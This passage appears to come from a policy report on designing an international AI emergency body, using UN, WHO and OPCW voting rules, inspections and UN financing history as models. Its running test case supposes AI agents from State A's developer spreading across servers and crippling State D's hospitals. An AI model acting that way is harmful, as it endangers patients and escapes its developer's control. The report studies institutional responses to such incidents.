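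Even this limited power has met resistance. The World Health Assembly's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) added a higher alert level, the "pandemic emergency", for communicable diseases that spread widely or are likely to. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Health Regulations Amendments*, several members of the US Congress feared that broader regulations might threaten American sovereignty, while many observers disputed this. Governments that can't veto a decision can still leave the organisation that makes it, as the United States left the WHO in January 2026 after rejecting the amendments in 2025.

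### Inspections that go ahead unless states stop them

The Chemical Weapons Convention's short-notice "challenge inspections" go further because they require a state to admit inspectors. The rules are in the convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*.

1. The requesting state sends its reasons to the Executive Council and the Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the inspections.
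2. The Director-General checks the paperwork and begins preparations. The inspected state must get at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives.
3. The Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It needs a three-quarter majority of all its members, who must consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The requesting and inspected states can't vote.
4. The inspected state must give access to establish the facts, but it can protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons.
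5. The final report goes to all members and must assess how well the inspected state cooperated.

In the third step, the inspection goes ahead unless 31 of the Executive Council's 41 members vote to stop it, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote to let it proceed. If the inspected and requesting states both have seats, nine abstentions among the other 39 members are enough to ensure that the inspection goes ahead.

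To discourage malicious requests, the convention also has the Council review each inspection afterwards. If the requesting state abused its right to request inspections, the Council can consider making it pay some of the cost. An AI treaty would need a similar check.

The possibility of an inspection may have deterred some violations, though that is hard to prove. No state is known to have requested one, so nobody knows whether inspectors would gain access if a powerful government objected. The voting rule is a good model for an AI body, but it has never been tested against pressure from such a government.

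### A majority vote to name the attacker

The OPCW's members used their power to outvote Russia over Syria. After Russia's vetoes ended the joint UN-OPCW investigation in 2017, the OPCW still had a team that could establish whether someone had used chemical weapons, but not who had used them.

Britain and other governments called a special session of the Conference of the States Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention, in which every member has one vote. Substantive decisions need two thirds of the votes cast, excluding abstentions. On 27 June 2018 the Conference voted 82 to 24, with Russia and Syria opposed, to have the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria.

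Russia argued that only the Security Council could assign blame and that the Conference had gone beyond the convention. Supporters replied that the convention exists to stop chemical attacks, and that members could reasonably ask the staff to report who had carried them out. The supporters had the better argument, because the new team could name an attacker but could not punish anyone. However, their majority amounted to only about 42% of the convention's 193 members, because many others abstained or stayed away.

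Syria refused to let the attribution team into the country, so the team relied on witnesses, samples, satellite images and other evidence from elsewhere. In April 2020 it reported reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had carried out three chemical attacks in March 2017. A year later the Conference suspended Syria's right to vote. Syria began cooperating with the team only after rebels overthrew the government in December 2024.

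The vote succeeded because it gave investigators a job they could do without Syria's cooperation. But they didn't publish their first findings until three years after the attacks. D couldn't wait that long for help, though it might want such a report later to claim compensation from A's developer.

### The Emergency Platform

António Guterres proposed a more general arrangement in a March 2023 policy brief. The General Assembly would give the Secretary-General standing authority to convene an "Emergency Platform" whenever a large enough crisis occurred. The Platform would be a set of procedures, rather than a permanent organisation, for bringing together governments, UN agencies, development banks, companies and others for a limited time.

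UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted his proposed Emergency Platform to start automatically in a crisis, without a new negotiation each time. His examples included major disruption in cyberspace or to global digital connections, so a large AI incident could have qualified. He expected participants to commit money, supplies or other help, but did not propose a power to compel them.

Governments removed most of the proposal for a UN Emergency Platform before they adopted the Pact for the Future, a broad agreement on reforming international cooperation, in September 2024. The Pact doesn't create the Platform or give the Secretary-General standing authority to start one. It supports his role in bringing countries together during a crisis and asks him to consider ways to improve the UN's response to "complex global shocks" within his existing authority and in consultation with member states.

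The Pact also uses the term "complex global shock" only for events that badly affect a significant proportion of countries and of the world's population. Hospital failures in D would not meet that definition, though a wider attack might.

Guterres asked for authority to organise meetings and coordinate help, and governments wouldn't grant even that in advance, which is a discouraging precedent for an AI body. But his proposal covered almost every kind of disaster, so almost every government had some reason to worry about it. States might accept automatic action more readily if it applied only to a short list of AI incidents and ended after a few days.

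### How the rules compare

| Rule | Who decides | Majority | Time limit | What it binds | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency session of the General Assembly | UN members | Two thirds of those voting | Can meet within 24 hours | UN staff and bodies, but not governments | More than a third of those voting; a host state can refuse entry |
| Debate after a veto | Nobody; it is automatic | None | 10 working days | The Assembly's president, who must call it | Nobody, once a state has cast a veto |
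| WHO emergency declaration | The Director-General, after expert advice | None | 48 hours to seek the affected state's agreement | No government | The Director-General, by not declaring |
| Challenge inspection | Any member, by requesting one | Three quarters of the Executive Council to stop it | 12 hours to stop it | All members of the convention | 31 of the Council's 41 members; the inspected state can refuse access unlawfully |
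| OPCW attribution decision, 2018 | All members of the convention | Two thirds of those voting | None | The OPCW's staff | More than a third of those voting; the state under investigation can refuse entry |
| Emergency Platform, as proposed in 2023 | The Secretary-General | None | None | No government | The Secretary-General, by not convening it |

Only the challenge inspection places a direct legal duty on the state under suspicion, and only if that state has joined the convention. The other rules are easier to use because they require less of the suspected state.

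A state can also defeat such a rule indirectly, by blocking appointments that the process depends on. The World Trade Organization (WTO) adopts rulings in trade disputes unless every member present, including the winner, agrees to reject them. This makes a ruling even harder to block than a challenge inspection. But the WTO appoints its appeal judges by consensus, and the United States refused to approve new ones from 2017. By December 2019 too few judges remained to hear a new appeal. A losing government can now keep a ruling from being adopted by filing an appeal that no one can hear.

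An AI treaty should use majority voting for appointments and the budget as well as for emergencies. Otherwise, a single state could wait until the head of the body retired and then block every successor.

### Two of the rules in the test case

Suppose the AI body's head has the same power as the WHO's Director-General. State D reports at eight on Monday morning that its hospitals are failing, and by the afternoon engineers have traced the hostile traffic to rented servers in States B and C. The head convenes an expert committee that evening.

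She also has to consult the affected country, and it isn't obvious which one that is. The harm is in D, the servers are in B and C, and the agents may have come from A. If the treaty copied the health rules without settling this, A could claim 48 hours for consultation. The treaty should define the affected country as the one where the harm occurs. A could then send its objections to the committee, but they would not delay the decision.

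By Tuesday morning the head could declare an emergency and recommend that B and C isolate the servers. A would have no vote, although B and C could still refuse.

D still needs to know whether more copies are running. Suppose A has joined the treaty, which also allows challenge inspections under the same rules as for chemical weapons. At nine on Tuesday morning, D requests an inspection of the developer's offices. A has until nine that evening to find 31 members willing to stop the inspection. A fails, and the inspectors land there at nine on Wednesday morning.

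The chemical rules would then allow A up to 108 hours after the team's arrival to negotiate the details of access, so the inspectors might not enter the offices until nine on Sunday evening. That delay is tolerable for a chemical plant, where traces can remain in the soil and equipment, but someone can erase a server in minutes. An AI treaty should require the developer to preserve its logs from the moment D makes the request and to give inspectors copies within hours. The inspectors could visit the offices later.

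The same voting rule might work better for temporary orders to isolate servers in B and C. An order could take effect after two hours unless three quarters of the body's council objected. The council should review the order afterwards in case D had named the wrong servers.

None of these rules can force A's government to cooperate. If A tells its developer to withhold the logs and has police turn the inspectors away, the body can record the refusal and report it to every member. Other governments might then restrict the developer's access to their markets or data centres, which could persuade A to negotiate. But D would still lack the logs and would have to plan its defence as if more agents were running.

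## Dividing the cost among states

A majority of member states can approve a response over one government's objection and still need that government's money to carry it out. An AI response body could copy the UN's system of assessed contributions, but its designers should first study how UN members have refused to pay and what consequences they faced.

### How the UN works out each state's share

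The General Assembly sets each state's share of the United Nations regular budget every three years. It adopted the scale for 2025 to 2027 on 24 December 2024 by 157 votes to 5, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024). The five states that voted against the scale must still pay their shares.

The aim is for members to pay broadly according to their means. The United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Contributions* (2024) gives the method:

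1. UN statisticians take each country's gross national income, the total income of its residents, convert it to US dollars and work out its share of the world total. They do this twice, using averages over three years and over six, and carry out the next three steps on both sets of figures.
2. They deduct part of the foreign debt of countries below the World Bank's high-income line. The formula assumes that a country repays its debt over eight years, so it deducts 12.5% of the debt for each year.
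3. They give a discount to countries where income per person is below the world average. If y is the country's figure and w is the world average, the discount is 0.8 × (1 − y/w). Countries above the average cover the cost, except the United States, whose share has a ceiling.
4. They apply the limits. No country pays less than 0.001% or more than 22%, and the least developed countries pay at most 0.01%.
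5. They average the two results.

India, for example, has about 3.15% of the world's income. Its income per person is $2,069, against a world average of $11,685, so the formula discounts its share by about 66%, to roughly 1.08%. The other steps raise it to 1.106%.

A country can lose this discount quickly. China's rate rose from 15.254% to 20.004% in a single revision, partly because its income per person passed the world average in the three-year figures. In that calculation, China stopped receiving a discount and started paying for other countries' discounts.

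Some members of the UN committee that reviews the scale complain that most of the debt relief goes to upper-middle-income countries, including a few that lend large sums abroad. Others reply that many developing countries still have heavy debts. An AI body could avoid years of this argument by adopting the UN scale as it stands, despite its flaws.

The ceiling helps only the United States. It was 39.89% in 1946, fell to 33.33% in 1954 and 25% in 1974, and has been 22% since 2001. In the latest calculation, it shifts the cost of about 3.3% of the budget from the United States to other members.

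### The surcharge on permanent members

The UN divides peacekeeping costs using a separate scale that sorts states into levels. The five permanent members of the Security Council form their own level. Most other rich countries pay the same percentage as they do for the regular budget, and all remaining states get a discount of between 7.5% and 90%. The permanent members cover all the discounts.

The United Nations' *Implementation of General Assembly resolutions 55/235 and 55/236* (2024) lists the resulting rates. In 2026 the surcharge raises each permanent member's rate by nearly 19%, and together they owe 61.7% of peacekeeping costs instead of 51.9%. India's share falls to 0.2212%. States can also bargain over their rates. The Bahamas, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia obtained a special 7.5% discount for 2025 to 2027, which the permanent members also cover.

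The UN then bills members for each mission. For the first half of 2025, China's bill for the mission in the Central African Republic was about $152.6 million before a small credit, according to the United Nations' *Peacekeeping Assessments* (2025).

The usual justification for the surcharge is that permanent members have a special responsibility for peace and can veto any mission that comes before the Council. This argument is weaker for an AI body that decides by majority vote, because the permanent members would pay extra without having a veto. The United States and China could reasonably pay more because they lead AI development, but that would be a poor reason to charge Russia extra.

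### Refusing to pay for Egypt and the Congo

The UN had no peacekeeping scale when the Assembly created the Emergency Force for Egypt in 1956. The Assembly divided the cost mainly according to the regular scale, with some relief for poorer members. The Soviet Union and its allies refused to pay. They argued that Britain, France and Israel had caused the crisis and should pay for the force, and that only the Security Council could create a military force.

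The Congo operation was much more expensive. In July 1960 the Council sent a force to the newly independent country, where the army had mutinied and Belgian troops had intervened. The force grew to nearly 20,000 people and cost about $400 million over four years. In 1961 it cost more than the UN's regular budget.

The Soviet Union had voted to send the force but turned against it after Patrice Lumumba, the Congolese prime minister it supported, lost power. It refused to pay for this operation too, as did France, which had abstained on the first resolution. In the test case, State A could similarly support a response on Monday, then refuse to fund it once investigators started asking about its developer.

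On 20 December 1961 the Assembly authorised the sale of up to $200 million in bonds to keep the UN solvent. It also asked the International Court of Justice whether members had a legal duty to pay for the two operations.

### The Certain Expenses opinion

Article 17(2) of the UN Charter requires members to pay the "expenses of the Organization" in shares set by the Assembly. The Court had to decide whether these expenses included peacekeeping costs. *Expenses of the United Nations for Peace-Keeping Operations* explains that the case covered the Emergency Force's costs from November 1956 and the Congo operation's from December 1960.

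On 20 July 1962 the Court answered yes, by nine votes to five, in the International Court of Justice's *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962). It reasoned as follows:

- The Charter refers to "expenses" without limiting them to administration. Where its drafters meant only administrative budgets, in a paragraph about the UN's specialised agencies, they used that word. The Assembly had also regularly approved spending on peace and security since the 1940s.
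- The Security Council's responsibility for peace is "primary" but not exclusive, and neither force was an enforcement action against a state.
- Spending has to serve one of the UN's purposes. If it does, the Court presumes that the UN had the power to undertake it.
- Even if the wrong part of the UN approved an operation, the cost can still be an expense of the whole organisation. A company may likewise have to honour a contract that the wrong manager signed.

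The last two points would be the most useful to an AI body. A state that did not want to pay would probably claim that the responders had exceeded their mandate. If every state could withhold money until it was satisfied that they had not, payment would in effect be voluntary.

Some of the dissenting judges argued that the Assembly can only recommend an operation of this sort, so a state that rejects the recommendation should not have to pay for it. The objection is serious because the majority's presumption lets most members spend a minority's money on something the minority considers illegal. An AI treaty could require an objecting state to pay under protest, with a refund if a tribunal later agreed with it.

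Hogg (1962), in *Peace-Keeping Costs and Charter Obligations*, treated the financing of UN operations as one of the organisation's most serious problems. The International Court of Justice's 1962 advisory opinion on these expenses was not binding by itself and did not solve the problem. The General Assembly accepted the opinion in December 1962 by 76 votes to 17, with 8 abstentions, but the Soviet Union and France still refused to pay.

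### Why the Soviet Union kept its vote

Under Article 19, the UN Charter's only penalty for not paying, a member loses its vote in the General Assembly when its arrears reach the amount it owed for the previous two full years. The Assembly can still let the member vote if conditions beyond the member's control prevented it from paying.

By 1964 the Soviet Union had passed this limit, with arrears of over $50 million, and France was about to. The United States wanted the Assembly to apply the rule. Soviet officials hinted that their country might leave the UN.

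When the Assembly met on 1 December 1964, its members avoided the question by not holding votes. They settled essential business in private, and the president announced decisions that nobody objected to, but the session achieved very little else. In February 1965 Albania forced a formal vote, but the United States called it procedural and let the Soviet Union take part.

That August, the US ambassador, Arthur Goldberg, announced that the United States would stop insisting on Article 19 but reserved the same right to refuse payment if it had strong enough reasons. The Assembly then agreed not to apply the rule to debts from the two operations and asked for voluntary contributions to cover them.

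Article 19 says that a member in arrears "shall have no vote", but the other members had to be willing to enforce this against the Soviet Union, a nuclear power, and many weren't. Dozens of newly independent countries had recently joined, and they wanted a working Assembly more than they wanted to win this dispute. They may have been right, since losing the Soviet Union as a member would have damaged the UN more than losing its money did.

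The United Nations is less lenient with small countries that fall behind on their dues. It reported that in June 2024 Afghanistan and Venezuela had no vote in the General Assembly because of their arrears. Afghanistan owed about $900,000 and could have recovered its vote by paying $228,000. Comoros, São Tomé and Príncipe, and Somalia were also over the limit, but the Assembly let them vote because it accepted that they could not pay.

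The rule has had some effect on a large state. In 1999 the United States came close to losing its vote and paid enough to keep it. The threat seems to work when a government values its vote and believes that other states will take it away.

### The special scale and the American cap

The Assembly found a more durable compromise after the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, when the Security Council sent a second Emergency Force to Egypt. In resolution 3101 that December, it divided members into four groups. The permanent members paid about 63% of the cost. Other rich countries paid their regular share, less developed countries paid a fifth of theirs, and the poorest paid a tenth. The Soviet Union accepted this arrangement, partly because the Council controlled the force.

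The Assembly had meant the scale for one mission but kept using it for 27 years. By then some countries had become rich but still had an 80% discount. In December 2000, resolution 55/235 replaced the four groups with ten levels. These depend mainly on income per person, and the UN updates them every three years.

Much of the pressure for that change came from the United States. In 1994 Congress passed a law that limited American payments to 25% of UN peacekeeping costs from October 1995, although the UN was charging the United States more than 30%. The law did not change what the UN charged, so the unpaid difference became arrears. A second law, in 1999, offered $926 million in back payments if the UN lowered the American share and made other reforms.

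The UN gave Congress part of what it wanted. The Assembly cut the ceiling on regular contributions from 25% to 22%, and the American media owner Ted Turner gave about $34 million to cover the difference for the first year. The American peacekeeping rate also fell, but it stayed above 25%. Congress raised its cap on peacekeeping payments for most of the following years, then let it return to 25% from 2017, and arrears caused by the cap began to build up again.

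The cap matters less now because the American rate has kept falling. Better World Campaign's *UN Explained 2025 Budget* (2025) put it at 26.15%, down from 27%, while China's had risen from 15% in 2019–2021 to almost 24%. At the 2026 rate, the cap would leave about $58 million of a $5.1 billion peacekeeping budget unpaid, and the United States owes far more than the cap can account for.

### The shortage in 2026

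India's representative, Surendra Adhana, told the Assembly's budget committee on 19 October 2026 that members owed $4.1 billion for peacekeeping, up from $3.7 billion a year earlier, according to Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026). He said two states, which he didn't name, owed roughly 88% of the total, or about $3.6 billion.

Most governments pay their UN assessments, and the unpaid contributions are concentrated among a very small number of large contributors. By 30 September, 141 members had paid in full, five more than a year earlier. The United States paid $725 million towards the regular budget and $102 million towards peacekeeping in September, but still owed more than $4 billion across both.

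The effects on peacekeeping began earlier. In October 2025 UN officials said they would have to send home 13,000 to 14,000 troops and police, about a quarter of those in 11 missions, according to TRT World's *UN to cut quarter of peacekeepers worldwide amid funding shortfall*. The Trump administration had cancelled about $800 million in peacekeeping funds and proposed to end American funding altogether in 2026, citing failures in Mali, Lebanon and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

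In July 2026 the Assembly approved a peacekeeping budget of $5.1 billion for the next 12 months, 10% less than before. The UN had also abolished some 2,900 posts under its regular budget in January. Navarro (2026), in *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs*, argues that such cuts address only spending, not income. He is right, because a smaller budget also reduces what each state owes, and if a state that owes 26% pays nothing, the organisation is still short of 26% of its budget.

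American officials make a reasonable point about value for money. At a budget meeting in May, the United States asked for clear mandates, missions of the right size and lasting savings, according to the United Nations' *Resuming Session ‘Under Considerable Strain’ of Ongoing UN Liquidity Crisis*. American pressure has also helped produce useful reforms, such as the removal of outdated discounts in 2000. But withholding contributions is a crude way to seek reform, since it cuts good missions as well as bad ones and hurts countries that have paid.

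When the UN runs short of money, it can delay reimbursing the governments that send soldiers, which leaves them with some of the burden. Geo News' *Pakistan reaffirms peacekeeping commitment amid deepening UN funding crisis* reported that Pakistan's ambassador warned in early 2026 that the shortage could affect their readiness and rapid deployment. An AI body would have less room to postpone payments, because civilian analysts and engineers would account for most of its costs and would leave if their salaries stopped. In peacekeeping missions, civilian staff account for only about 26% of budgets, according to casquebleu's *The contingency plan for peacekeeping financing, explained*.

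### A body that costs $100 million a year

Suppose states create an AI response body with a yearly budget of $100 million, which is about 2% of what the UN has budgeted for peacekeeping. If they divide the cost by the 2026 peacekeeping scale, the five largest bills are these:

| State | Rate | Yearly bill |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 26.1371% | $26,137,100 |
| China | 23.7657% | $23,765,700 |
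| Japan | 6.9300% | $6,930,000 |
| Germany | 5.6920% | $5,692,000 |
| United Kingdom | 4.7415% | $4,741,500 |

These five states owe about $67.3 million in total. By contrast, Tuvalu owes $100, and the 45 least developed countries together owe $19,700.

If the United States pays nothing, the body is $26.1 million short. The other members would have to pay 35% more to fill the gap. If they don't, and they all pay their own shares on 1 January, the body can spend at its planned rate until the last week of September. If State D then had an emergency in October, the body would have no money left to pay analysts to respond.

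If the United States caps its share at 25%, the shortfall is $1,137,100, or the cost of perhaps five or six specialists at $200,000 each. That would be unwelcome but manageable. The 1994 law concerns UN peacekeeping and wouldn't automatically cover a separate AI body, though Congress could easily pass a similar law. If the United States and China both paid nothing, the body would lose half its income.

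A poorly designed accounting rule could make the shortfall grow. For about 80 years the UN had to return unspent money to members as credits against later bills, even if it had never received the money. Suppose the AI body had the same rule and divided the credits using the same scale as its bills. After a year without American money, it would have spent $73.9 million of its $100 million budget, so it would credit members with the missing $26.1 million. Its bills for the second year would then total only $73.9 million, and if the United States again paid nothing, the body would collect about $54.6 million.

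Guterres warned of "imminent financial collapse" unless members paid or changed this rule. The Assembly overhauled it in July 2026 (Onmanorama, 2026). An AI body should return only money it has received.

### Starving a body that nobody can veto

If an AI body has no veto, states may be more likely to refuse to pay for it. A permanent member that strongly opposes a Security Council mission can usually block it, and so avoid being billed. In a body with majority rule, a state that loses a vote may have no better way to resist than withholding money, as the Soviet Union did with the 1956 force. A veto doesn't guarantee payment, however. The Soviet Union voted for the Congo operation and then refused to pay for it, and the United States now underfunds missions it voted for.

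The harm A could do depends on which permanent member it is. If A were Russia and paid nothing, the $100 million body would lose about $2.5 million, which Japan or Germany could cover. If A were the United States or China, the body would lose roughly a quarter of its budget. A serious incident is also most likely to begin in one of those two countries, because they have the leading developers.

A large payer can also use its money to change the voting rules. In 1985 Congress threatened to cut the American contribution to 20% of the UN's regular budget unless larger contributors got more say over spending. The following year the General Assembly decided to seek the widest possible agreement on budgets, although the Charter lets two thirds of voting members decide them. This gave large payers much of the influence they had asked for. An AI body could lose majority voting in the same way, even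 if its founders wrote it into the treaty.

### Making states pay

There are several remedies, and the UN's experience gives some idea of how well each would work.

The most familiar penalty for not paying is losing the right to vote. Under the UN's rule, which applies once a member owes two years of contributions, the United States could owe the AI body about $52 million before losing its vote. A limit of one year would be better, and the treaty should apply it automatically so that members don't have to decide whether to confront a powerful state. Poor countries would still need exceptions.

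The United States may soon owe the UN two years of dues, the point at which a member can lose its vote. At 2026 budget levels, two years of US dues would be about $4.2 billion, not much more than the country already owes. The official limit is probably higher, because it is based on earlier years, when budgets were larger. The government could also keep its vote indefinitely by paying just enough to stay below the limit.

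The main objection to a stricter rule is that the state might leave. Trump has already withdrawn the United States from major UN agencies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Much Does the U.S. Fund the United Nations?*, so other governments would have to take that threat seriously. A state with no vote also has less reason to cooperate in an emergency. The body should never punish a non-payer by withholding warnings, because agents that spread through one country's servers could reach all other countries' servers.

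Charging interest would discourage governments from paying late to help their own cash flow. The UN doesn't charge it, but the International Telecommunication Union charges 3% a year for the first six months and 6% after that. At those rates, a year's delay on the American bill would cost about $1.2 million. This could persuade a finance ministry to pay in January instead of December. It would do little about a refusal on principle, since the government would probably refuse to pay the interest too, and the body couldn't force it to pay.

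A lower ceiling would make the body less dependent on one state. Sweden's prime minister, Olof Palme, suggested this for the UN in 1985. The body could also spread the cost by using the UN's regular scale, which has no surcharge for permanent members and smaller discounts for poorer states. The table compares the bills for the $100 million body. The last column assumes all other members share the extra cost in proportion to their current peacekeeping rates.

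| State | Peacekeeping scale | Regular scale | Peacekeeping scale with a 15% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $26.14 million | $22.00 million | $15.00 million |
| China | $23.77 million | $20.00 million | $15.00 million |
| Japan | $6.93 million | $6.93 million | $9.68 million |
| Germany | $5.69 million | $5.69 million | $7.95 million |
| United Kingdom | $4.74 million | $3.99 million | $6.63 million |
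| India | $221,200 | $1.11 million | $309,000 |
| Barbados | $2,800 | $7,000 | $3,900 |

The 15% ceiling reduces the most the body could lose if one state withheld payment by more than $11 million, but every member below the ceiling would pay about 40% more. Japan and Germany would be subsidising two larger economies, and they might reasonably ask for more influence in return. A lower ceiling also rewards states that withhold payment. The UN has lowered the American ceiling several times, and the United States still owes it more than $4 billion.

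The regular scale is easier to defend because nearly all UN members already accept it for other purposes. But it would reduce the American bill by only $4 million and make India's five times larger. Equal shares would cost every UN member about $518,000, which Germany could easily pay but Tuvalu could not reasonably be asked to.

The regular scale with a 15% ceiling may be worth trying for a body this small. The ceiling would raise the other members' bills by about 21%, an increase of roughly $1.2 million for Germany and $230,000 for India. Governments that would reject such an increase in their peacekeeping bills might accept it here, because the sums are low. The largest payer could still leave the body $15 million short, so the body would need enough in reserve to get through an emergency without that payment.

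## Reserves, voluntary funds and levies on developers

Assessed contributions can arrive months after an emergency begins, even if every government intends to pay. An AI response body therefore needs a reserve before its first incident. It could raise this from governments, donors or AI companies.

### Why assessed money comes late

The UN can't bill members for a new operation until the General Assembly has approved the funding. UN staff estimate the cost, an advisory committee of budget experts reviews the estimate, the Assembly's budget committee negotiates over it, and the full Assembly decides. Members then have 30 days to pay, and most take longer. Only 55 members paid their 2026 regular-budget bills on time, according to an Indian statement reported by Business Standard.

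A recent operation in Haiti illustrates the delay. The Security Council created a support office there on 30 September 2025 to supply an international force fighting gangs, according to the UN Mine Action Service's page *United Nations Support Office in Haiti*. The Secretary-General's first budget report for the office, *Budgets for the periods from 1 October 2025 to 30 June 2026* (2026), came out 133 days later, on 10 February. The office could start work before then because the General Assembly had allowed it to spend up to $271 million through June, the United Nations reported. Even so, equipment from existing UN stocks wasn't due in Port-au-Prince until March.

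An AI body would need similar permission to spend, but it could not use that permission without cash. In July 2026 the UN's finance chief, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said the organisation had no cash beyond August. He promised to save the yearly meeting of world leaders by "scrounging around and stopping other payments", according to The Hitavada's *UN risks going broke by Aug end* (2026).

### The Peacekeeping Reserve Fund

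The UN General Assembly's *Establishment of a Peace-keeping Reserve Fund* (1992) created a fund, with its level set at $150 million, that the Secretary-General has controlled since January 1993. He can lend money from it to a new or growing mission, which repays the loan when members pay their bills. The Assembly planned to fill the fund with money left over from missions in Namibia and on the Iran-Iraq border and with surplus cash from the regular budget, without asking existing members for new money.

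The fund soon ran low. By the mid-1990s, according to the United Nations, it had received $65.1 million and lent out $64.9 million, which left $204,353 for the next emergency. It was still waiting for another $85.7 million.

In December 1994 the Assembly restricted the loans to new missions, expanding missions and unforeseen costs, so established missions could no longer use the fund to cover ordinary late payments. In 2022 the Assembly partly reversed this and let the Secretary-General use $110 million for the everyday cash needs of existing missions. casquebleu explains that the Assembly kept back only $40 million because new and expanding missions had never needed more than that at one time. At the 2026 budget level, UN peacekeeping costs about $14 million a day, so the whole fund would last less than 11 days and the $40 million less than three.

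Missions that run short can also borrow from one another, and if that isn't enough, the UN delays paying the countries that send troops. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *UN Peace Operations Gone Broke* points out that all these methods can ease late payment but can't make up for a large underpayment. The UN entered 2026 with no cash reserve. Borrowing between missions will probably become harder in 2027, because the mission in Lebanon, which has more cash than most, ends on 31 December 2026.

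An AI body should keep its emergency reserve in a separate account and forbid its managers to use it for routine salaries. They will be tempted to do so when a large contribution is late, especially if no incident has happened for a year or two. If they give in, the body could already be spending its reserve on routine expenses such as rent when D reports that its hospitals are failing.

### Who can release the money

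The Secretary-General can commit a limited sum to starting or expanding a peacekeeping mission before the General Assembly approves the mission's budget. In June 2010 the Assembly raised the limit from $50 million to $100 million, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Peacekeeping Budget of $7.2 Billion* (2010). He can also commit up to $50 million worth of equipment from UN stocks. But the cash has to come from what is available in the Peacekeeping Reserve Fund, and he needs the advisory committee's agreement first. He also needs a Security Council decision on the mission, which A could veto.

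A smaller power under the regular budget would suit an AI emergency better. The UN General Assembly's *Unvorhergesehene und außerordentliche Ausgaben für den Zweijahreszeitraum 2010-2011* (2009) let the Secretary-General make unforeseen commitments in 2010 and 2011, normally with the same committee's consent. He could commit the first $8 million a year without that consent if he certified that the spending concerned peace and security. That amount would fund a team costing $10 million a month for about 24 days.

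Humanitarian agencies can get money faster through the Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF), which took its present form in 2005 and pays for urgent aid after disasters and in wars. UN agencies apply through the senior UN official in the affected country, and the UN's humanitarian chief can approve a grant within days without a vote by governments. Donors refill the fund each year but have given much less than the General Assembly's target of $1 billion.

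The WHO set up its Contingency Fund for Emergencies in 2015, after its slow response to Ebola in West Africa. The fund can release money within 24 hours and usually covers the first few months of a response. On 8 May 2018, the day the Democratic Republic of the Congo announced a new Ebola outbreak, the WHO released $1 million from it.

| Source | Size | Who can release it | How it refills |
|---|---|---|---|
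| Peacekeeping Reserve Fund | $150 million, with $40 million kept for new and expanding missions | The Secretary-General, within limits the Assembly sets | Missions repay loans when members pay |
| Secretary-General's authority for new missions | Up to $100 million from the reserve fund | The Secretary-General, with the advisory committee's agreement | It is a permission and holds no money of its own |
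| Central Emergency Response Fund | Target of $1 billion a year | The UN's humanitarian chief | Yearly donations |
| WHO Contingency Fund for Emergencies | Target of $100 million | The WHO's leadership | Donations |

An AI body could combine the release rule of the humanitarian and health funds with the refill rule of the peacekeeping fund. Its head could release the first $10 million alone and publish the reasons within a day. Larger sums could follow unless three quarters of the body's council objected. Every member would then owe its share of the money spent, even if it had opposed the operation. Some governments will dislike letting one official spend $10 million, but D's hospitals can't wait a month for the money, and an auditor can check the accounts afterwards.

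### The Cyprus force

Relying on donations alone might appear to avoid disputes over unpaid bills, since no state is billed. The UN tried this in Cyprus in March 1964, when the Security Council recommended a peacekeeping force as fighting between Greek and Turkish Cypriots threatened to become a war between Greece and Turkey. Because the Soviet Union and France were still refusing to pay for the UN forces in Egypt and the Congo, the Council left the cost to the countries that sent soldiers, the government of Cyprus and anyone else who wished to contribute.

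The Council expected the force to stay for three months, but donors were still paying for it 29 years later, and their contributions never covered its costs. By the early 1990s the accumulated shortfall was about $200 million, and the UN was roughly ten years behind in repaying contributing countries. Denmark withdrew its troops in 1992 and Canada followed in 1993.

On 11 May 1993 Russia vetoed a draft resolution that would have replaced donations with assessed contributions, because it didn't want the extra cost. Sixteen days later the Council adopted a compromise by 14 votes to none, with Pakistan abstaining. Voluntary contributions would continue, and all UN members would pay the remaining costs from mid-June.

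Cyprus and Greece, the two governments most closely concerned, kept paying. In the 2010–11 budget, Cyprus covered a third of the force's net cost and Greece gave $6.5 million, together a little under half of the $56.33 million total.

Defenders of voluntary funding could fairly point out that the force operated for 29 years. It lasted because the troop-contributing countries absorbed the deficit, and some of them had their own reasons to prevent a war between two NATO members. An AI body would employ analysts who could leave for another job within weeks. It also couldn't count on the state it was helping to pay a third of the cost, since D may be poor and will have hospitals to repair.

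### The World Bank's pandemic insurance

Insurance can turn a small yearly payment into a large sum during an emergency. In 2017 the World Bank launched the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, which sold bonds to investors and made similar contracts with insurers, for total cover of $425 million. Donor governments paid most of the high interest that investors received. Poor countries would receive some or all of the money if an outbreak met certain conditions, and otherwise investors would get their capital back.

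The conditions for a coronavirus were strict. The outbreak had to have lasted 12 weeks and killed at least 250 people in eligible countries, including at least 20 in a second country, with cases still increasing.

An outside modelling firm confirmed on 17 April 2020 that the COVID-19 outbreak met the conditions for payment, 78 days after the WHO had declared an emergency. By then the disease had killed about 150,000 people. The facility then paid about $196 million, the most it could pay for a coronavirus, to 64 countries, an average of about $3 million each. It had paid no insurance money for the Ebola outbreak that began in eastern Congo in 2018, which killed over 2,200 people, because too few of them died outside the country.

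The World Bank set the conditions because investors wanted figures that no government could easily manipulate, and because a 12-week wait kept them from paying for outbreaks that would have ended anyway. But money meant to stop an outbreak early is of little use if it arrives after the outbreak has become large.

An insurer would probably want similar proof for an AI incident, such as confirmed deaths, effects in several countries and evidence that AI was the cause. In the test case, the insurer would have a financial reason to agree with A that nobody had proved where the agents came from. Insurers also have few past AI incidents on which to base a price. A policy might still help if it refilled the reserve afterwards, when a three-month delay would be only an inconvenience.

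### Charging AI companies

AI developers could pay part of the cost, since their products create the need for the body. Oil importers already pay for spills in this way. The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds grew out of the wreck of the tanker *Torrey Canyon* off Britain in 1967. They work as follows:

1. The owner of the tanker, usually through an insurer, pays for the damage up to a limit.
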